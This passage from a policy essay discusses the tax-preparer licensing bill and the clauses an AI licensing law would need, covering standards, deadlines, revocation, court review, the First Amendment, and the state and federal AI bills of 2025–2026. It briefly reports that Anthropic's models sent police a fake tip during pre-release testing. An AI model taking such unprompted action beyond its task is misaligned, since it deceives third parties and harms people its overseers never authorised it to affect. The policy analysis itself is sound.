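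The bill bars the IRS from requiring an exam, although each course must check that the preparer "sufficiently understood" the material. A 2019 bill to restore the agency's power included an exam, according to the Senate Finance Committee. So does H.R. 1983, a pending House bill that would add preparers to section 330, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. The compromise is awkward because the limited evidence, from Oregon and California, favors exams over classes. The power to act on a pattern of errors may do more good than the classes because it is based on the preparer's actual work. The IRS could also assign classes on the subjects a preparer had been getting wrong.

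The license would still not cover AI tax services. The bill's qualifications apply to individuals, and the IRS's 1985 ruling excuses software sellers from putting a preparer number on customers' returns. A preparer who kept misapplying the child credit could lose the right to prepare returns, but a company whose AI made the same mistake would have no preparer number for the IRS to revoke.

### The case that this is licensing by another name

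In June 2025, the free-market think tank R Street and other groups urged the Finance Committee to drop these provisions, arguing that the classes would turn a registration system into an occupational license (R Street, 2025). Their listed contact was Dan Alban, the lawyer who won *Loving*.

They are right to call this a license, because someone without a valid number could not lawfully prepare returns for pay, and the IRS could refuse the number to people it found unfit. Leaving out the exam makes the license easier to get, but anyone refused one would still be barred from preparing returns for pay.

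The groups also argued that the change was unnecessary because the IRS already runs suitability checks on applicants. According to the committee's summary, though, anyone who pays the fee can get a number. The IRS can look into an applicant's past without clear power to act on what it finds, which would explain both accounts and is a fair reason for Congress to specify the grounds on which it can act.

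Their estimate that up to a fifth of the industry would close comes from a 2012 article about the earlier program, which had an exam. The burden on part-time preparers is a better argument. Eighteen hours of classes is 27 minutes per return for someone with 40 clients, but less than three minutes for someone with 400. A part-time preparer may well quit, as two of the plaintiffs in *Loving* expected to.

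Some preparers would keep working illegally as "ghost preparers", who leave their names off returns so that the IRS cannot trace them. The bill would make willfully omitting a valid number a felony, with up to three years in prison. But the felony and the higher fines for a missing number would apply only to returns filed more than 18 months after enactment, while the license requirement would begin after 180 days. For about a year, preparers would have a new reason to hide but would not yet face the stronger penalties. The House could fix this by using one date for both, though any change would send the bill back to the Senate.

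Two months before the groups' letter, Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, argued that the provisions "strike a reasonable balance" between protecting taxpayers and limiting the burden on preparers (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025). Whether they do depends mostly on how many hours the IRS requires, because 18 is the maximum and the agency could require only six.

### The clauses an AI licensing law needs

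An AI licensing law would need more clauses than the tax bill, because an AI product changes faster than a person does and several companies may share responsibility for it. The table pairs each clause with an earlier attempt that failed or had problems without it.

| Clause | What happened without it | What Congress has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the license | The IRS lost because preparers were not "representatives" | Whether the law binds the model's developer, the company selling a service built on it, or both |
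| What is illegal without it | The 2026 export letter depended on treating the use of a model as an export | Whether the ban covers training, internal use, public access or release of the weights |
| The standard | A court threw out the FTC's order to LabMD as too vague to enforce | What the applicant must prove, and by what kind of evidence |
| Power to adjust | The EPA could not change pollution thresholds that Congress had fixed | Which definitions and numbers the agency may revise |
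| Deadline | Developers in the White House review could not be sure when they might release | How long the agency has, and who wins if it does nothing |
| Updates | A certificate can outlive the model that was tested | Which changes need a new application |
| Revocation | Utah may end its AI agreements at any time, for any reason | The grounds, and how long an emergency suspension may last |
| Hearing and court review | The 2018 export act blocks most ordinary challenges | Who hears an appeal, in which court and how soon |
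| Published reasons | Outsiders could not check why Anthropic received the first export letter | What the agency must disclose about each decision |

Deciding who needs a license is easier for a service than for a general model. A tax statute could borrow the test from the 1985 ruling and cover anyone who sells software that applies the tax law to a customer's facts.

Legislators have mostly regulated general models based on the amount of computing used in training and the company's revenue. California's law on frontier models, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both numbers are easy to check but poor measures of danger, since training methods improve and a smaller model can learn from a larger one's answers. A statute should therefore let the agency change the computing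 threshold, with limits on how far and how often. Otherwise, an agency that lowered the threshold would face the same legal problem as the EPA did when it rewrote its permit thresholds.

A license that applies only when a company sells a model would miss some of the incidents that led to the calls for licensing. Anthropic's models sent police a fake tip during testing, before any sale. A law meant to prevent such accidents would have to cover internal use above some level of capability. That power would be much more intrusive because it would give officials access to a company's research. Whether Congress needs it depends on the harm it wants to prevent. Licensing sales could be enough for inaccurate tax advice, which hurts nobody until someone receives it.

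The statute has to set a standard that applicants can meet. Federal law lets regulators license a nuclear reactor if it provides "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and the Supreme Court would probably accept a similarly broad standard for AI. But nuclear regulators can interpret that phrase using decades of engineering practice, and AI has no equivalent. Congress could make the standard more specific by naming the dangers it covers, such as help with biological weapons or unauthorized break-ins, and requiring the developer to show by specified tests that its safeguards work against them. For a professional service, the natural comparison is with humans who do the same work. An AI tax service could meet a demanding but attainable standard by making no more errors than enrolled agents do on the same cases.

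A licensing statute would have to say what happens when the agency misses a deadline, because otherwise the agency could refuse an application by ignoring it. Under the Cicero Institute's model bill for medical AI, the applicant automatically gets a provisional license. Automatic approval suits products whose mistakes are small and reversible, such as software that formats tax returns, but not the release of a dangerous model's weights, which is irreversible. For such a release, Congress could extend the deadline once and then let the company ask a judge to order the agency to decide.

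Since 2022, Congress has let the FDA approve a medical device together with the manufacturer's plan for future changes, so that the company can make those changes without applying again. An AI company could similarly submit a plan describing how it would retrain its model, which tests the new version must pass, and what result would make it stop.

The court review clause is the most likely to prevent a repeat of June 2026, when the Commerce Department lifted its restriction on Anthropic before a judge could rule. Congress cannot order courts to decide disputes that are over, but it can waive the government's immunity and let a company recover limited damages for an unlawful refusal. The case could then continue even after officials reversed their decision. Congress could also require the agency to publish its reasons within days, leaving out details that would help attackers, so the next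 company could see how officials had interpreted the law.

### Limits that would remain

A clear statute removes the objection that decided *Loving*, but a license on something that produces words must also satisfy the First Amendment, which is its hardest constitutional test. Courts call a requirement to get permission before speaking a prior restraint, and they are very suspicious of it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required theaters to submit films to censors. It held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove in court that the film is unprotected.

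Daniel Bernstein's encryption case shows how those rules could apply to software. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no effective review by a court. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place. The ruling is therefore not a precedent, but it is still useful to drafters because Congress could have written the missing safeguards into the law.

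Courts have not settled how much of an AI model is speech. In 2001 another federal appeals court held that computer code is speech but that the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does than what it expresses. In 2025 the judge in the Character.AI case said she was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. A license based on whether a model can break into computers would regulate what the model does, and it would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. One that let officials consider a chatbot's political answers would almost certainly be struck down. A vague standard such as "harmful" might be too, because officials could use it to judge those answers.

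Licensing requirements for professional services are somewhat easier to defend under the First Amendment. When the Supreme Court let Lowe keep selling his stock newsletters, three justices wrote separately that the government may license someone who exercises judgment on behalf of a particular client, but not someone who publishes to the general public. An AI that manages one customer's savings is more like a personal adviser than a newsletter publisher. The Court gave this distinction less support in 2018, when it refused to recognize "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. But it still allowed states to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, which arguably includes preparing a tax return.

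Due process protects a company that already has a license. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a trainer after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a full hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee him a prompt one afterward. An AI regulator could therefore pull a dangerous product immediately if it then gave the company a prompt hearing. A company with only one product might not survive the 180 days the tax bill allows.

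An AI agency that wanted to fine license holders for deceiving it should expect to sue in federal court. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the SEC could not seek fines for securities fraud before its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury.

A licensing statute would take time to apply after it passed, however it was drafted. A 2009 Government Accountability Office study of 16 federal rules found that they took about four years on average to complete. The IRS's exam for tax preparers was on a similar schedule. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period.

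Congress can shorten the wait by writing temporary rules into the statute. The tax bill does this on a small scale by accepting the courses already approved for the IRS's voluntary program until the agency publishes its own list. For AI, the statute could start with named tests and let the agency replace them after public comment. It should also specify how it treats products already on sale. Requiring everyone to be licensed on the first day would either shut down the industry or, more likely, lead the agency to postpone enforcement.

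### What the states have required

State legislatures can license AI companies without permission from Congress under their general power to protect the public, unless a federal law overrides the state rule or the rule interferes too much with interstate trade. Three large states have instead chosen milder controls on frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
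| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of the three requires state approval before a release. New York requires registration, which the state has already opened. Illinois requires something closer to an examination by a private auditor.

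Earlier versions of this legislation were stronger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's disclosure law. Under both bans, the developer would have judged the risk itself and answered for it later, so neither was a license. Two governors still considered them too strict, which suggests that the main obstacle to a state license is political.

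The disclosure laws are also weak because each developer writes its own framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its promises but cannot do much about a company that promises little. The laws would still help a future licensing agency, because published frameworks would show what developers already do and incident reports would show where those practices fail. The IRS had neither kind of evidence about tax preparers in 2009.

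### What the federal bills would allow

The federal proposals of 2026 differ mainly in what the government could do about a model it considered dangerous.

| Proposal | Power it would give the government | Could officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House discussion draft) | License private verifiers, require audits twice a year, refer violations to the attorney general | Not directly |
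| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Block dangerous models | Yes, by acting against a particular model |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court | Yes, by acting against a particular model |
| MONITOR Act | Approve advanced models before release | Yes, by withholding approval |

The House draft would license only the auditors, so it would avoid most of the constitutional problems with prior restraint. But the attorney general would have to act quickly after a bad audit and could do nothing about weights that people had already downloaded.

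The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older proposal that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, falls between auditing and approval. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing program at the Energy Department, and a company that released a model without taking part could owe at least $1 million a day. The model would not need to pass, so the bill would give officials information before a release but no power to block the release.

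Of these 2026 proposals, only the MONITOR Act would create a license in the strict sense, so it most needs the clauses on standards, deadlines and review. If the agency were short of staff, licensing would be delayed for every advanced model, which would benefit developers with models already on sale.

The bills that would let officials block a model avoid that line, but they work only if officials hear about the model in time. Merger law offers a tested solution. Since 1976, it has required companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger may go ahead. To stop it, they normally have to persuade a federal judge.

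An AI law modeled on merger review would require a developer to send its test results to an agency 30 days before releasing a frontier model. To block the release, the government would have to sue and prove that the model is dangerous. This is much closer to what *Freedman* requires of a censor than the Senate negotiators' draft, which would have officials block the model and leave the company to challenge the decision. The agency would need enough staff to read the results and prepare a case within the month, and the judge would need authority to keep the model off the market while deciding the case.
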